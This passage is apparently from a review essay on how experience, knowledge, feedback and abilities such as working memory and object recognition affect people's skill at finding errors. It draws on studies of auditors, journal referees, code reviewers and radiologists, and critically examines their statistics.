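Some researchers found that experts judge well, and others found that they judge poorly. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) observed that the two groups had studied different experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the subject matter doesn't change. Shanteau argued that the characteristics of the task explain much of the difference. Experts tend to do well when what they judge is stable, similar problems recur, they can break a problem into parts, and they find out how earlier judgements turned out. He put auditors among the professions with mixed results.

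Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals at work, agree in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Learning them takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. Skill can be learned even when outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player often loses a hand, for example, but good play reliably improves the odds. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the two conditions are linked, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

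Technical checking often meets the first condition. The same kinds of error recur in programs and accounts, and they leave similar signs. A proof is either valid or not, even when it is hard to tell which. Checking meets the feedback condition much less well, and the feedback checkers do get is lopsided.

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong, and flags 12, six correctly and six as false alarms. The authors will soon tell her about the false alarms. Nobody tells her about the four errors she missed, because they are among the 88 claims she passed and look the same to her as the 84 sound ones. If she learns from these responses, the easiest lesson is to flag fewer claims. That raises her threshold, so she misses more errors, while her sensitivity (d′) stays the same. Because fewer people complain, she may think experience has improved her judgement.

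Davis and Solomon (1989), in *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*, make a similar case about auditors. Auditors never learn the correct value for some of their judgements, such as how reliable a company's control system is, so they may aim for judgements they can justify, even if those aren't right. Davis and Solomon describe an auditor who judges a company's controls to be strong and therefore tests fewer individual transactions in detail. Other tests can still contradict him, but he has cut back one of the checks most likely to show that he was wrong. They conclude that experience is a suspect substitute for expertise in many accounting tasks, and that using it this way probably explains many of the inconsistent results in earlier research.

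### What auditors learn from the errors they meet

In *Experience Effects in Auditing* (Bonner, 1990), Sarah Bonner suggested that another reason for the inconsistent results was that researchers had often ignored which knowledge a task needs and when auditors normally acquire it. Experienced auditors have an advantage only on the parts of a judgement where their experience has taught them something relevant.

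What auditors learn from the errors they encounter may also depend on what they already know. Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997), in *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience*, tested this on 65 accounting students standing in for new auditors. Auditors can sort accounting errors by transaction cycle, the part of the business where they arise (such as sales or investments), or by audit objective, which is what went wrong (such as recording a sale in the wrong year or billing a customer twice). The researchers used nine errors to teach each student one of these systems, continuing until the student could sort all nine correctly.

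A day or two later, the students watched the nine errors on a screen in 49 showings of ten seconds each. They had to remember the errors, but nobody mentioned counting. Under each system, one category of error appeared 7 times, another 14 and another 28. The researchers then asked how often each category had appeared.

| True frequency | Average estimate, system taught | Average estimate, system not taught |
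|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| 14 | 13.4 | 14.2 |
| 28 | 19.2 | 15.5 |

The students underestimated the differences in both cases, but they were better at ranking the categories they had learned. The average rank correlation between estimated and true frequencies was 0.54 for the taught system and 0.18 for the other. The researchers then listed and explained the categories of both systems and asked again. The gap narrowed, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.25. Bonner and colleagues concluded that explaining categories later can't easily make up for not having known them during the experience.

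Timing may not fully explain the gap. The first lesson included 18 questions with feedback, which the students repeated up to four times, while the later help was only a list with explanations. More thorough teaching afterwards might have closed more of the gap.

Students also needed prompting to use what they had learned. Bonner and colleagues asked them to divide 100 hours of audit work to detect as many errors as possible. Students who had just estimated the error frequencies gave more hours to the more frequent categories, while those who divided the hours first gave the most time to the rarest category. Knowing where errors are common helps a checker decide where to look, but Bonner and colleagues did not test whether the students would have recognised an error in a real set of accounts.

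Experienced auditors can also have the right knowledge but fail to use it. In *Knowledge Structure and the Estimation of Conditional Probabilities in Audit Planning*, Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995) showed the same nine errors, again 49 times in total, to 47 auditors with an average of just over three years' experience. When asked to group the errors however they liked, most auditors grouped them by audit objective. Audit plans, however, are usually organised by transaction cycle, so auditors take one cycle at a time and ask what might have gone wrong in it.

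Some auditors estimated how likely an error that violated a given objective was to come from a given cycle, which matched the way they grouped errors. Their average estimates were 41% when the true figure was 14%, and 57% when it was 57%. The others estimated how likely an error from a given cycle was to violate a given objective. They gave 49% when the true figure was 14% and 46% when it was 57%, so their answers didn't follow what they had seen. The same pattern appeared when the auditors divided up their working hours. Both groups could sort errors by either system about equally well when told to, and the auditors had learned the overall frequencies. They had difficulty retrieving the experience in the order the task required.

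The difference between the groups' probability estimates was only just significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04), so its size is uncertain. If the difference is real, a checker's experience may help more when the task is reorganised to fit that experience. For example, a code reviewer who remembers bugs by their cause might find more of them with a checklist organised by cause than by going through a program file by file.

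### Do referees improve with service?

Journal referees check research for years, often without learning whether they were right. They may see the editor's decision and the other referees' reports, but a flaw that everyone missed might never be discovered. Callaham and Tercier (2007) studied about 300 experienced referees at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors rate each report. Training and experience predicted the ratings poorly, and referees who had finished their medical training less than ten years earlier did slightly better than the others. Callaham and McCulloch (2011) then followed ratings at the same journal over 14 years. Most referees' ratings declined, but only slightly per year.

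The ratings measure how useful a report was to an editor, not how many errors the referee found. Some of the decline could also come from editors becoming stricter or senior referees having less time. But if years of refereeing alone produced much improvement, some of it would probably show in the editors' ratings.

### What follows for a young field

In a field that is only a few years old, a checker's seniority is weak evidence of skill unless someone has tested it. Even the most senior checkers have at most a few years of experience, often without settled answers to learn from. The field may also lack agreed categories of error to teach newcomers before they start work, and if Bonner and colleagues are right, newcomers without such categories will learn less from the errors they come across. Teaching categories too early is also risky, because checkers may organise their memory around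 ones that later turn out not to fit the work.

A field can create some of the missing feedback. Checkers can practise on documents with deliberately planted errors, like those used in a training trial with journal referees, or on old papers whose flaws came to light later. Radiology trainees can work through scans with confirmed diagnoses and learn the answer after each one. A field can also use a slower, more reliable method to recheck a random sample of the work its reviewers have passed. For the reviewer who passed 88 claims, rechecking 20 of them would turn up about one of her four missed errors on average. Measuring her skill would take many such samples, but finding even one missed error would give her feedback she would never get from authors' complaints.

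Much of the value of intelligence at work seems to come from learning the job faster, which is less of an advantage when reliable feedback is scarce. But checkers in a new field also have to reason about unfamiliar material, and the study of schoolchildren reading about robots suggests that intelligence helps more there. None of the studies of auditors or referees measured both effects.

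## Who finds the defects in computer code?

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's change to a program and reports any mistakes, usually before the change takes effect. Researchers can plant defects in a change and count how many each reviewer finds. They have also given some of these reviewers memory tests and asked about their experience, a combination that the studies of auditors and referees lacked.

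### An experiment with 50 developers

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, ran what they describe as the first study of working memory and success at code review. Fifty people completed it, of whom 46 were professionals and 40 had at least three years of professional development experience. Each reviewed one small and two large changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor to which none of them had contributed. The changes contained 22 defects. Three were already in the original code, and the researchers planted the rest.

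| Change | Lines shown | Defects | Delocalised defects | Average share found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 1 | 59% | 8 minutes |
| Large A | 490 | 9 | 2 | 35% | 24 minutes |
| Large B | 233 | 10 | 3 | 35% | 27 minutes |

The small change, which let users rearrange the columns in a file browser, contained both kinds of defect. One part of the code defined an operation that takes a column's old position first and its new position second, but another part called it with the new position first. Each part looks correct by itself, so a reviewer had to compare the two to find this delocalised defect. The other two defects were localised in the checks on whether a column's position was valid, and a reviewer could spot them without reading any other part.

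After the reviews, 45 of the developers took an optional test of working memory capacity. It had the usual mix of memorising and arithmetic, and the maximum score was 50.

Baum and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a correlation based on rankings, to measure the link between reviewers' memory and the number of defects they found. τ is the share of all possible pairs of reviewers in which the one with the better memory score found more defects, minus the share in which that reviewer found fewer, with an adjustment for ties. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.24 would mean that the reviewer with the better memory found more defects in 62% of pairs, and a τ of 0.05 would mean 52.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

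| Factor | All defects (τ) | Delocalised (τ) | Localised (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory score | 0.05 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Time spent reviewing | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Professional experience | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Current review practice | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Java experience | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Screen height | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Working memory was related only to finding delocalised defects. Time was the strongest factor for both delocalised and localised defects. Professional experience was as closely related to finding delocalised defects as working memory was, and it was also related to finding localised ones. Working memory and professional experience were almost unrelated (0.04), so the link with one was not simply due to the other. Experience with Java, the language of the code, made hardly any difference, perhaps because nearly everyone knew enough of it.

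The figure for screen height shows why the others need to be read with caution. Sixteen of the original participants came from a single company and did the reviews in a quiet room on standard equipment. Reviewers in that setting tended to have taller screens and to find more defects, so the screens themselves may have had no effect. A taller screen could still help by showing more code at once, which would leave a reviewer less to remember.

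Baum and colleagues also built a regression model, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. For every ten points on the memory test, reviewers found about 0.9 more of the six delocalised defects. One standard deviation on the test was about 7 points, which corresponds to about 0.6 more defects found, and the average reviewer found 2.1. According to the model, a reviewer would need about 28 more minutes to make the same gain, and the average reviewer spent about an hour on all three changes. If the estimate is right, working memory had a worthwhile effect on finding this kind of defect.

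### How firm is the result?

With 45 people, each τ has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the true τ for delocalised defects, estimated at 0.24, could be close to zero or above 0.4. Baum and colleagues had predicted a positive link in advance and used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.019. This was below their threshold of 0.025, which they used because they were testing two hypotheses. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value and miss that threshold. They also did not test whether the τ for delocalised defects was reliably higher than the τ for localised defects. The regression estimates are probably too optimistic, because a computer procedure chose the factors from more than a dozen candidates to fit the same 45 people.

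The experiment's delocalised defects were also less varied than the term suggests. Three of the six were the same mistake, two values passed in the wrong order, so half of them tested only whether people with better working memory are better at noticing swapped values.

Other problems may have hidden part of the effect. Half of the developers scored 45 or more out of 50 on the memory test, so the test could not distinguish good memories from very good ones. Of the 92 developers who submitted the small review, 24 gave up during the first large review and 13 during the second. On average, those who dropped out had less review practice and had done worse on the small change. Range restriction has probably weakened the correlations, and Baum and colleagues expect stronger effects in a more representative sample.

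The developers were told to report anything they suspected was a defect, even if unsure, and the analysis counted only the real defects they found. The results therefore don't show whether working memory improves sensitivity (d′) or is just associated with reporting more.

### Why the kind of defect matters

Sixteen of the 22 defects were localised, which largely explains why working memory was almost unrelated to the total number found. The same reviewers could have produced a noticeably higher correlation if there had been fewer misspelled messages and missing checks and more contradictions between distant parts of the code. A researcher's choice of defects can therefore affect whether working memory seems to matter. Which result to apply should depend on the mix of errors in the real work, which is unknown in most fields.

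Reviewers can also deal with delocalised defects in ways that rely less on memory, such as writing notes or putting the two parts side by side. Those who practised reviewing more often found more of these defects, and so did those who took more time. Baum and colleagues tested whether the order in which the tool shows the parts of a change matters. If reviewers struggle because they have to remember one part while reading another, showing related parts together should help, especially people with lower memory scores. The median reviewer found more defects per hour when related parts were shown together (10.1, compared with 7.0), but the averages were close (9.9 and 9.1) and the difference was not statistically significant. Among reviewers with below-median memory scores, the gap in medians was wider (11.9 and 7.2) but also not significant.

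The size of a change had a much clearer effect. The drop from 59% to 35% is not a fair comparison, because the large changes contained different and perhaps harder defects. Baum and colleagues therefore compared the swapped-value defects, which appeared in both the small change and Large A. Of the 50 developers, 38 (76%) found the one in the small change. Among the 25 who reviewed Large A as their first large change, only nine found the first of its two swaps. Ten of the 25 had found the swap in the small change but missed this one, and nobody found this one after missing the swap in the small change.

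If the large changes had overloaded people's working memory, those with lower scores should have been affected more. Baum and colleagues tested for this and found nothing close to significant. Reviewers may instead have put less effort into each line, and memory can't help someone find a contradiction between two parts of a change if they have skimmed one of them. They spent about 8 minutes on 31 lines and about 24 minutes on the 490 lines of Large A, so they went through the large change more than five times as fast.

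In *Examining the Effects of Layout and Working Memory on UML Class Diagram*, Sharif, Park and colleagues studied a task in which nearly every defect can be found only by comparing a diagram with a written description. They gave 89 students two class diagrams, which chart a program's components and the relations between them, and a description of what each program should contain. The students answered five questions about each diagram by marking part of it as a match with the description or as a defect. The researchers then tested the students' memory for rows of letters, numbers and shapes, and their ability to recognise rotated figures, a measure of spatial ability.

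Each diagram came in two layouts, so there were four sets of results. Memory scores correlated with accuracy at 0.13 to 0.34, and the correlation was statistically significant in two sets, one for each program. Mental rotation scores correlated with accuracy at 0.07 to 0.28, which was not significant in any set. Sharif and colleagues describe the memory link as depending on the layout, since it was significant in one layout for the first program and in the other layout for the second. But the same 46 students produced both significant results, so it is just as likely that the two groups of students differed, or that the pattern is chance.

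There is also some doubt about what the accuracy score measured. Four of the five correct answers for each program were "defect", so a student who ticked "defect" every time would have scored 4 out of 5, which is better than the average in all four sets (between 2.5 and 3.5). A student could therefore score well by ticking "defect" readily instead of by telling defects from correct code. The memory test was also too easy, with an average of 13 out of 14. The study is some evidence for a modest link between memory and this kind of checking, but we can't tell from it how strong the link is.

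### Knowledge, experience and review skill

Working memory may also help reviewers indirectly, by helping them learn to program. Baum and colleagues summarise *Programming Skill, Knowledge and Working Memory Among Professional Software Developers* (Bergersen and Gustafsson, 2011) as finding that working memory influenced programming performance through programming knowledge, which in turn depended on experience. Researchers found the same pattern of mediation among soldiers.

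Bergersen and Gustafsson studied programming, so we have to assume that the same pattern holds for finding someone else's mistakes. Baum and colleagues did not test their reviewers' programming knowledge, so we can't tell from their study whether the link with delocalised defects was direct or indirect. They also used unfamiliar code, which may have made general ability look more important than it is in everyday reviews, where people can draw on their knowledge of the program.

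Bergersen and Gustafsson also found that working memory was associated with programming experience. According to *What makes a great programmer?* (2011), a blog post about the paper, they speculated that people with poor working memory are more likely to leave the profession. If so, part of the apparent benefit of experience would come from these departures, and range restriction would make working memory look less important among those who remain. Baum and colleagues' data support this only partially, since working memory was almost unrelated to years of professional experience, though its correlation with Java experience was 0.22.

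Researchers on software reviews have often assumed that expertise matters most. Sauer et al. (2000), in *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews*, identified individuals' task expertise as the "primary driver" of review performance. They based this view on a theory of how groups perform and presented it with propositions for future research. Later authors who cite the claim as an established finding overstate its certainty.

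*Do Individuals' Experience and Task Training Really Affect Software Review Performance?* (Wong and Wilson, 2003) tested this question, apparently on the same 192 students whose defect reports two lecturers had judged. The number of true defects found correlated at 0.18 with experience of software reviews and at 0.05 with experience in the software industry. Students with more review experience also handed in fewer incomplete reports (−0.26). Training in reviewing correlated at 0.21 with true defects and 0.28 with net defects, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

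The correlations for training are higher than those for experience, but only those for experience were significant. This is probably because Wong and Wilson calculated the training correlations only for the students who had been trained, about 36 people. In a group that small, a correlation of 0.28 could easily be chance, but the result is also a poor basis for concluding that training doesn't work. Wong and Wilson also mark the correlation of 0.05 as significant, which it could not be with 192 people, and elsewhere they report the same relationship as 0.54.

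Even with cleaner statistics, this would be a weak test of what Sauer et al. proposed. Only about a quarter of the students had ever reviewed software, and the average experience was three months, so the study mostly compared a little experience with none rather than beginners with experts. The developers in Baum and colleagues' experiment had a wider range of experience, and the link with professional experience was somewhat stronger there, at 0.24, but still far too weak to make experience a "primary driver".

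### Familiarity with the code

Experiments on unfamiliar code leave out one of the main advantages working reviewers have. Someone who has maintained a program's payment system for five years knows which parts depend on each other and which mistakes people have made there before. That knowledge makes some delocalised defects easy to find, because the reviewer already knows what the distant part of the code does.

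Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, studied this kind of knowledge in the records of six large projects, including the Linux kernel and the Apache web server. They measured a developer's experience as the time since that person's first message to the project's mailing list. For expertise, they added up the reviews a developer had taken part in and the changes that person had made to the code, giving less weight to older work:

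expertise in month m = sum over every month w up to m of (work in month w) / (m − w + 1)

Recent work counts for more, so ten pieces of work from this month count as 10, and ten from four months ago count as 2. Reviewers scored higher on both measures than the developers who wrote the changes. When developers reviewed changes before accepting them, the typical author had been on the project for 275 to 564 days, depending on the project, and the most experienced reviewer for 708 to 1,110 days.

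Open-source developers choose what to review, and those interviewed mostly kept to code that interested them and fell within their expertise. They would rather ignore a change than rush through it. On FreeBSD, an operating system, 66% of the changes sent to the mailing list received no response, compared with 3% on Subversion, a program that tracks changes to files. The records come from experts reviewing the code they know best, so they can't show how the same experts would do with code they had not chosen.

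*Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, finds clear evidence that a reviewer's experience affects the quality of reviews. In a study of more than 100,000 reviews from open-source projects, reviewers with more expertise in the relevant part of the system gave better reviews. Studies at Microsoft and Mozilla and of the open-source projects Qt and OpenStack found the same. In Chromium, the open-source browser, files checked by experienced reviewers were less likely to have security weaknesses. At Mozilla, reviewers with more requests waiting were worse at catching bugs. But one study of students in their twenties and forties found no difference by age or development experience.

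These studies cover real reviews, often over many years, which is their major advantage over a one-hour experiment. But, as usual with naturally occurring errors, nobody knows the total number of defects. Rigby and colleagues counted the issues that reviewers discussed, which include questions and false alarms, because open-source developers don't record the number of real defects. A reviewer who knows the code well may ask fewer questions and so appear less effective. Experts may also look worse than they are if managers give them the riskiest changes, or better if well-run parts of a project have both experienced reviewers and good code.

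The field studies agree often enough that familiarity with the code probably does help reviewers find defects. They don't show how much of the advantage comes from ability, because developers who become experts on a subsystem may also be the ones who learned it fastest. Separating the two would require testing reasoning ability among reviewers with different degrees of familiarity with the same code. Baum and colleagues tested memory among people who were all new to the code, and the field researchers compared familiarity without testing ability. This gap also makes it harder to predict how well people will review AI-written code, since they may have to check large amounts of code that no colleague knows well.

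### Can a checklist make up the difference?

If experienced reviewers do better partly because they know what to look for, a checklist should help everyone else. Later researchers tested this using the same three changes to jEdit and the same 22 defects. They recruited 70 Java developers through an outsourcing company in India and assigned them at random to three groups. One group reviewed the code however they liked. Another had a checklist of 18 items, written so that at least one item related to each defect without giving it away. The third had a guided version of the checklist, which took them through the code one section at a time and showed only the items relevant to that section.

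Neither checklist had a consistent effect. Developers who used the ordinary checklist did better on Large B, the hardest change, where it also reduced the mental effort they reported. Those who used the guided checklist found more defects in the small change, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for stress, time spent reviewing and hours already worked that day. They found slightly fewer on Large A, and the guided checklist added about half an hour to the whole session. The researchers suggested that a rigid sequence suits a short review but hinders a longer one.

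Contrary to what the researchers expected, developers who reported more mental effort found more defects in the small change. Making a review feel easier therefore does not always improve it, because some of the effort may go into understanding the code.

The developers found so few defects that the checklists had little chance of showing an effect. They found 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in Large A and 2.4% in Large B, which comes to about 1.3 of the 22 defects overall. Baum and colleagues' participants had found about 8.4 of the same 22. This gap of about seven defects is far larger than any difference that either study linked to memory or checklists.

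Experience is an obvious explanation, since 72% of the developers in the checklist study did not regularly review code, whereas 32 of Baum and colleagues' 50 did so at least weekly. But the groups differed in other ways. Baum and colleagues' participants were mostly volunteers, a prize draw gave them a reason to do well, and the weakest had tended to drop out. The developers in the checklist study took part as an assignment at work. They also understood less of the code, correctly answering 36% and 46% of the questions about it after the two large reviews, compared with roughly 60% in the earlier experiment. A checklist item about whether two values are in the right order is little help to a reviewer who doesn't understand what the values are for.

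## Who finds the errors in financial accounts and medical images?

The developers who got little out of a checklist may not have understood the code well enough to use it. In auditing and radiology, researchers have measured both knowledge and ability in the same people to try to compare how much each matters. An auditor examines a company's accounts for errors large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. A radiologist reads medical images for signs of disease. Although a tumour isn't a mistake that anyone made, finding one is much like finding a bug, because both tasks involve picking out a few abnormal items among many normal ones.

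### Knowledge, ability and years in auditing

Bonner and Lewis (1990), in *Determinants of Auditor Expertise*, started from the view that auditors combine innate ability with knowledge gained from particular experiences and training. They gave auditors several audit tasks and measured various types of knowledge and ability. They found that more experienced auditors did better on average, but that knowledge and ability explained the differences in performance better than a simple measure of general audit experience did.

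These findings fit together if experience helps mainly by giving auditors knowledge, and if auditors with the same number of years have learned different things. For example, an auditor who has spent six years on banks that trade complicated financial instruments has worked as long as one who has spent six years on chains of shops, but only the bank auditor is likely to notice that a company has valued an interest-rate contract wrongly.

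The comparison slightly favours knowledge and ability, because several measures have more chances to fit the data than one. The word "innate" is also too strong, because a test given to working adults measures their current ability, which partly reflects their education. Because auditors have already passed examinations and interviews, range restriction has probably weakened the measured link between ability and performance.

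In a 1993 paper on judgement in accounting, Robert Libby and Joan Luft named four determinants of performance: ability, knowledge, motivation and environment. Researchers often leave out motivation and environment, although either can produce a difference in performance that looks like a difference in skill. An auditor on a tight deadline may miss an error she would normally find. Differences in motivation are a particular problem when researchers compare professionals with volunteers.

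### Are experienced auditors just more able?

Experienced auditors might do better because the more able people stay in the profession and become managers. Bonner designed her experiments on experience to test for this. She compared managers, who have about five to seven years' experience, with staff auditors who had two, on two similar tasks. One, which staff auditors already do, was to assess control risk, the risk that a company's controls will fail to prevent or detect a material error. The other, in which staff auditors had little or no training, was to assess analytical risk, the risk that an auditor's analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, will fail to detect such an error.

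If managers simply had more ability, they should have done better on both tasks, but if their advantage came from what they had learned, it should have been much larger on analytical risk. Bonner looked separately at how auditors chose relevant information and how they weighted it, and found that managers' knowledge helped with both only in assessing analytical risk.

This makes general ability an unlikely explanation for the managers' advantage but doesn't rule it out. General ability may matter more when people have little training, as it seemed to for the schoolchildren who read about robots, whereas Bonner assumed it would help about equally on both tasks. If the managers were more able, that alone could have given them a larger advantage on the less familiar task.

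Bonner describes two earlier studies that gave auditors both an auditing task and a test unrelated to auditing. In one, experienced auditors were better than inexperienced ones at judging how often different errors occur in financial statements, but no better at judging how often different words occur. In the other, they were better at using analogies to explain an unexpected change in a company's figures, but no better on a general test of analogies. The advantage seems to have come from what they knew about auditing. But because these studies compared group averages, they don't show that reasoning ability is irrelevant. Within each group, the better reasoners might still have been the better auditors.

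More knowledge did not always lead to better reasoning. David Frederick and Libby told auditors about a weakness in a company's controls and asked how likely certain errors were, separately and together. Two errors can't be more likely to occur together than either is to occur at all, but experienced auditors judged the combination more likely than each of the two errors. Inexperienced auditors made this mistake with only one of them. Bonner attributes this to the experienced auditors' knowledge of which errors a weakness produces. Knowing that a weakness tends to cause both errors could make the pair seem a natural result. This knowledge probably helps auditors decide what to look for, but it would also lead them to overestimate the chance of finding both errors.

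Experience may also soon stop helping with simple tasks. In a survey that Bonner cites, partners and managers at large firms thought auditors needed an average of 1.3 to 2.9 years' experience for internal control work, depending on the task. An earlier study found no significant relation between experience and judgements about payroll controls among auditors with one, two, or three or more years' experience. Nearly all of them gave most weight to whether different people handled different duties, such as authorising and recording payments. Bonner points out that auditors learn this principle in their first courses, so they had little more to learn about it from experience.

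### What auditors learn about errors

In *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge*, Tubbs gave 95 people at four levels of experience 15 minutes to list as many errors as they could that might occur when a typical wholesaler or manufacturer makes sales, records what customers owe and receives their cash. People with more auditing experience listed more errors and fewer incorrect items. Greater willingness to write things down cannot fully explain this result, because it would have increased both.

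They also listed more atypical errors. This could matter a lot in practice, since an auditor is unlikely to look for an error she has never thought of, and standard procedures already target the common ones. In a second task, Tubbs tested which features of errors stood out to people. The control objective that an error violated became more prominent with experience, but the department where the error occurred did not. This agrees with the later finding that most auditors, when free to choose, group errors by objective.

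An auditor who can list many kinds of error could still overlook a real one in a pile of invoices. Tubbs also compared different people at each level, so some of the increase could come from less knowledgeable auditors leaving the profession.

A study described by NC State looked at this sort of knowledge in audits of income tax, a difficult part of many companies' accounts. Audit offices that have dealt with more complex tax issues seem to develop expertise in them, and the researchers found that offices with this expertise audited tax accounts better. When a company had to correct its tax figures, later tax misstatements were also less likely if its audit office had this expertise. The researchers measured offices, not individual auditors, and did not test ability. Offices that handle complex tax work may also attract more able staff, so hiring could explain some of the apparent effect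 of knowledge.

### An ability to recognise objects

Psychologists have asked whether some people, before any training, are better than others at the visual side of radiology. Smithson, Eichbaum and Gauthier (2023), in *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images*, describe a general ability, which they call *o*, to recognise objects. People who are good at telling apart objects of one kind tend to be good at it with other kinds too.

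Researchers estimate this ability with tests that use invented objects, so that nobody does well through familiarity, as a birdwatcher might with pictures of birds. In one test, people memorise six figures called Greebles, then pick them out from similar figures, at first from the same angle and later from new ones. In another, they see two objects in quick succession and decide whether they are the same object, even if the size or angle has changed. Scores on the two tests correlate at only about 0.3, partly because the tests look so different. But their average is a good estimate of the ability, correlating at about 0.8 with an estimate based on six tests.

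Object recognition ability is separate from general intelligence in that it predicts scores on other recognition tests even after researchers control for intelligence and visual working memory. The Vanderbilt Kennedy Center goes further in its summary of earlier work by the same laboratory, reporting that differences in visual ability are not associated with IQ. A hospital that chose trainee radiologists by their examination results would therefore learn little about how well they recognise objects.

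### Finding nodules in chest X-rays

Sunday, Donnelly and Gauthier (2017), in *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging*, developed the Vanderbilt Chest Radiograph Test, which measures how well people learn to find lung nodules, small abnormal spots that may be cancer. On each trial, people see two chest X-rays side by side. One of the four lungs contains a cancerous nodule, which doctors had confirmed with a more detailed scan, and people click where they think it is. They then see the correct image outlined and the nodule circled for two seconds. They get no other teaching about what nodules look like, so they have to learn from these examples.

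Guessing would give a score of 25%. The 108 online participants averaged 53%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two qualified chest radiologists and three trainees averaged 81.5%, almost three standard deviations higher. With five professionals, the comparison is better evidence that the test measures something relevant to radiology than of the exact size of the gap. Motivation may also have differed, since professionals have a reputation to protect and the online participants earned 75 cents for this test and an object recognition test together.

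Among the online participants, scores on the X-ray test correlated at 0.23 with scores on the object recognition test (plausible range 0.04 to 0.40). Their correlation with scores on a face memory test was 0.12, which was not significant, but the two correlations did not reliably differ. The overlap with object recognition is small, so the X-ray test mostly measures something else.

Four of the medical professionals also took the object recognition test. The two trainees scored 78% and 81%, and both qualified radiologists scored 94%, compared with an overall average of 72%. Sunday and colleagues suggest that people with good visual skills may be the ones who choose radiology and succeed in it, though the professionals may also have tried harder. If visual skill does affect who becomes a radiologist, comparing radiologists with other people will make some of that skill look like a result of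 training.

### How much ability adds to experience

The same researchers then gave the X-ray test to radiologists and non-radiologists and measured their fluid reasoning and object recognition. *Both fluid intelligence and visual object recognition ability relate to nodule detection* (2018) reports that experience in radiology accounted for about 50% of the differences in scores, and fluid reasoning and object recognition together for a further 15%.

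Experience explains 50%, so the 15% is nearly a third of the rest. Among people with the same experience, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 (the square root of 0.15 / 0.50) between test scores and the best combination of the two abilities. That is much higher than the 0.24 correlation between working memory and finding delocalised defects in code, although the two studies used different kinds of correlation. The true correlation is probably lower than 0.55, because a combination chosen to fit one group usually fits new people less well.

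The researchers' summary doesn't divide the 15% between the two abilities. Smithson and colleagues report that object recognition correlated at 0.28 with nodule detection in this study after controlling for intelligence, so it was not just a proxy for IQ. Fluid reasoning could also be expected to help on this test, because people had to work out from feedback what nodules have in common, and reasoning tests are meant to predict how well people learn from examples. A radiologist with twenty years' experience already knows what nodules look like, so reasoning may help her less in her daily work.

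The 50% also depends on who took part. The sample ranged from people who had never read an X-ray to qualified radiologists, and experience would probably account for much less among radiologists alone. The order of the analysis matters too, because the researchers removed the effect of experience before looking at ability. Radiologists have passed many examinations and are likely to score higher on reasoning tests than the average person, so any advantage that ability gave them over non-radiologists would count towards experience.

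These points mostly suggest that 15% understates how much ability contributes across the whole sample. It is harder to know whether that figure applies to working radiologists, because their abilities vary less. Sunday and colleagues also warned that the X-ray test might be too easy for experts, which would hide differences between them.

### Does visual ability need feedback?

Smithson and colleagues tested how feedback affects the link between object recognition and learning. They taught people with no medical training to recognise cancerous white blood cells. Participants first saw six labelled examples of cancerous cells and six of healthy ones. They then did 60 trials, from easiest to hardest, picking the one cancerous cell out of three. Some people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and others only after the first ten. In a final version, people had neither examples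 nor feedback.

| Study | Feedback | Participants | Average correct | Correlation with object recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 10 trials | 80 | 64.5% | 0.03 |
| 2 | First 10 trials | 122 | 61.5% | 0.11 |
| 2 | All 60 trials | 122 | 66.5% | 0.26 |
| 3 | None, and no examples | 51 | 30% | −0.01 |

The averages for study 2 cover only the last 50 trials, where the two versions differed. Guessing would give 33%, so people in study 3 learned nothing. A few examples and ten rounds of feedback were enough to double accuracy. Additional feedback made less difference to the average, and the evidence that it helped at all was inconclusive. But it seemed to affect who did well. With feedback on every trial, people with better object recognition learned to classify the cells more accurately, but with limited feedback they had little advantage.

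Smithson and colleagues think the explanation lies in how people classified the cells. Size was a reliable clue to which cell was cancerous in nine of the first ten trials, but in the second half it worked only a third of the time. People who stopped getting feedback after the tenth trial couldn't discover that "choose the biggest" had stopped working. Those who kept getting feedback could drop the rule and compare each cell with ones they remembered, a strategy that the researchers expect object recognition to help with. The pattern of mistakes partly supports this explanation. The link between how often people got a trial right and whether size was a useful clue on it was weaker with full feedback (0.31) than with limited feedback (0.40) or none (0.56).

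The difference between the two versions is uncertain. Smithson and colleagues report that the data favoured a higher correlation with full feedback over an equal or lower one by about 8 to 1. But the correlations were 0.26 with full feedback and 0.11 without it, with 122 people in each group, and a conventional test shows that a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine if feedback made no difference (one-sided p ≈ 0.11). The low correlation in study 1 strengthens the case for a difference somewhat. The researchers did not test intelligence, so some of the 0.26 could reflect general ability.

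If they are right, the value of ability depends partly on the conditions in which people learn. A hospital that recruited trainees with excellent visual ability would gain little if nobody told them which of their readings were wrong. The chest X-ray test gave feedback on every trial, so its links with object recognition and fluid reasoning were also found under good learning conditions. In an earlier pilot without feedback, people performed no better than chance. Trained radiologists may benefit from their ability even without feedback, since they can compare a new case with many they remember. Smithson and colleagues suggest that object recognition could therefore matter even more for experts, but they tested only novices.

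### What radiologists see in a fifth of a second

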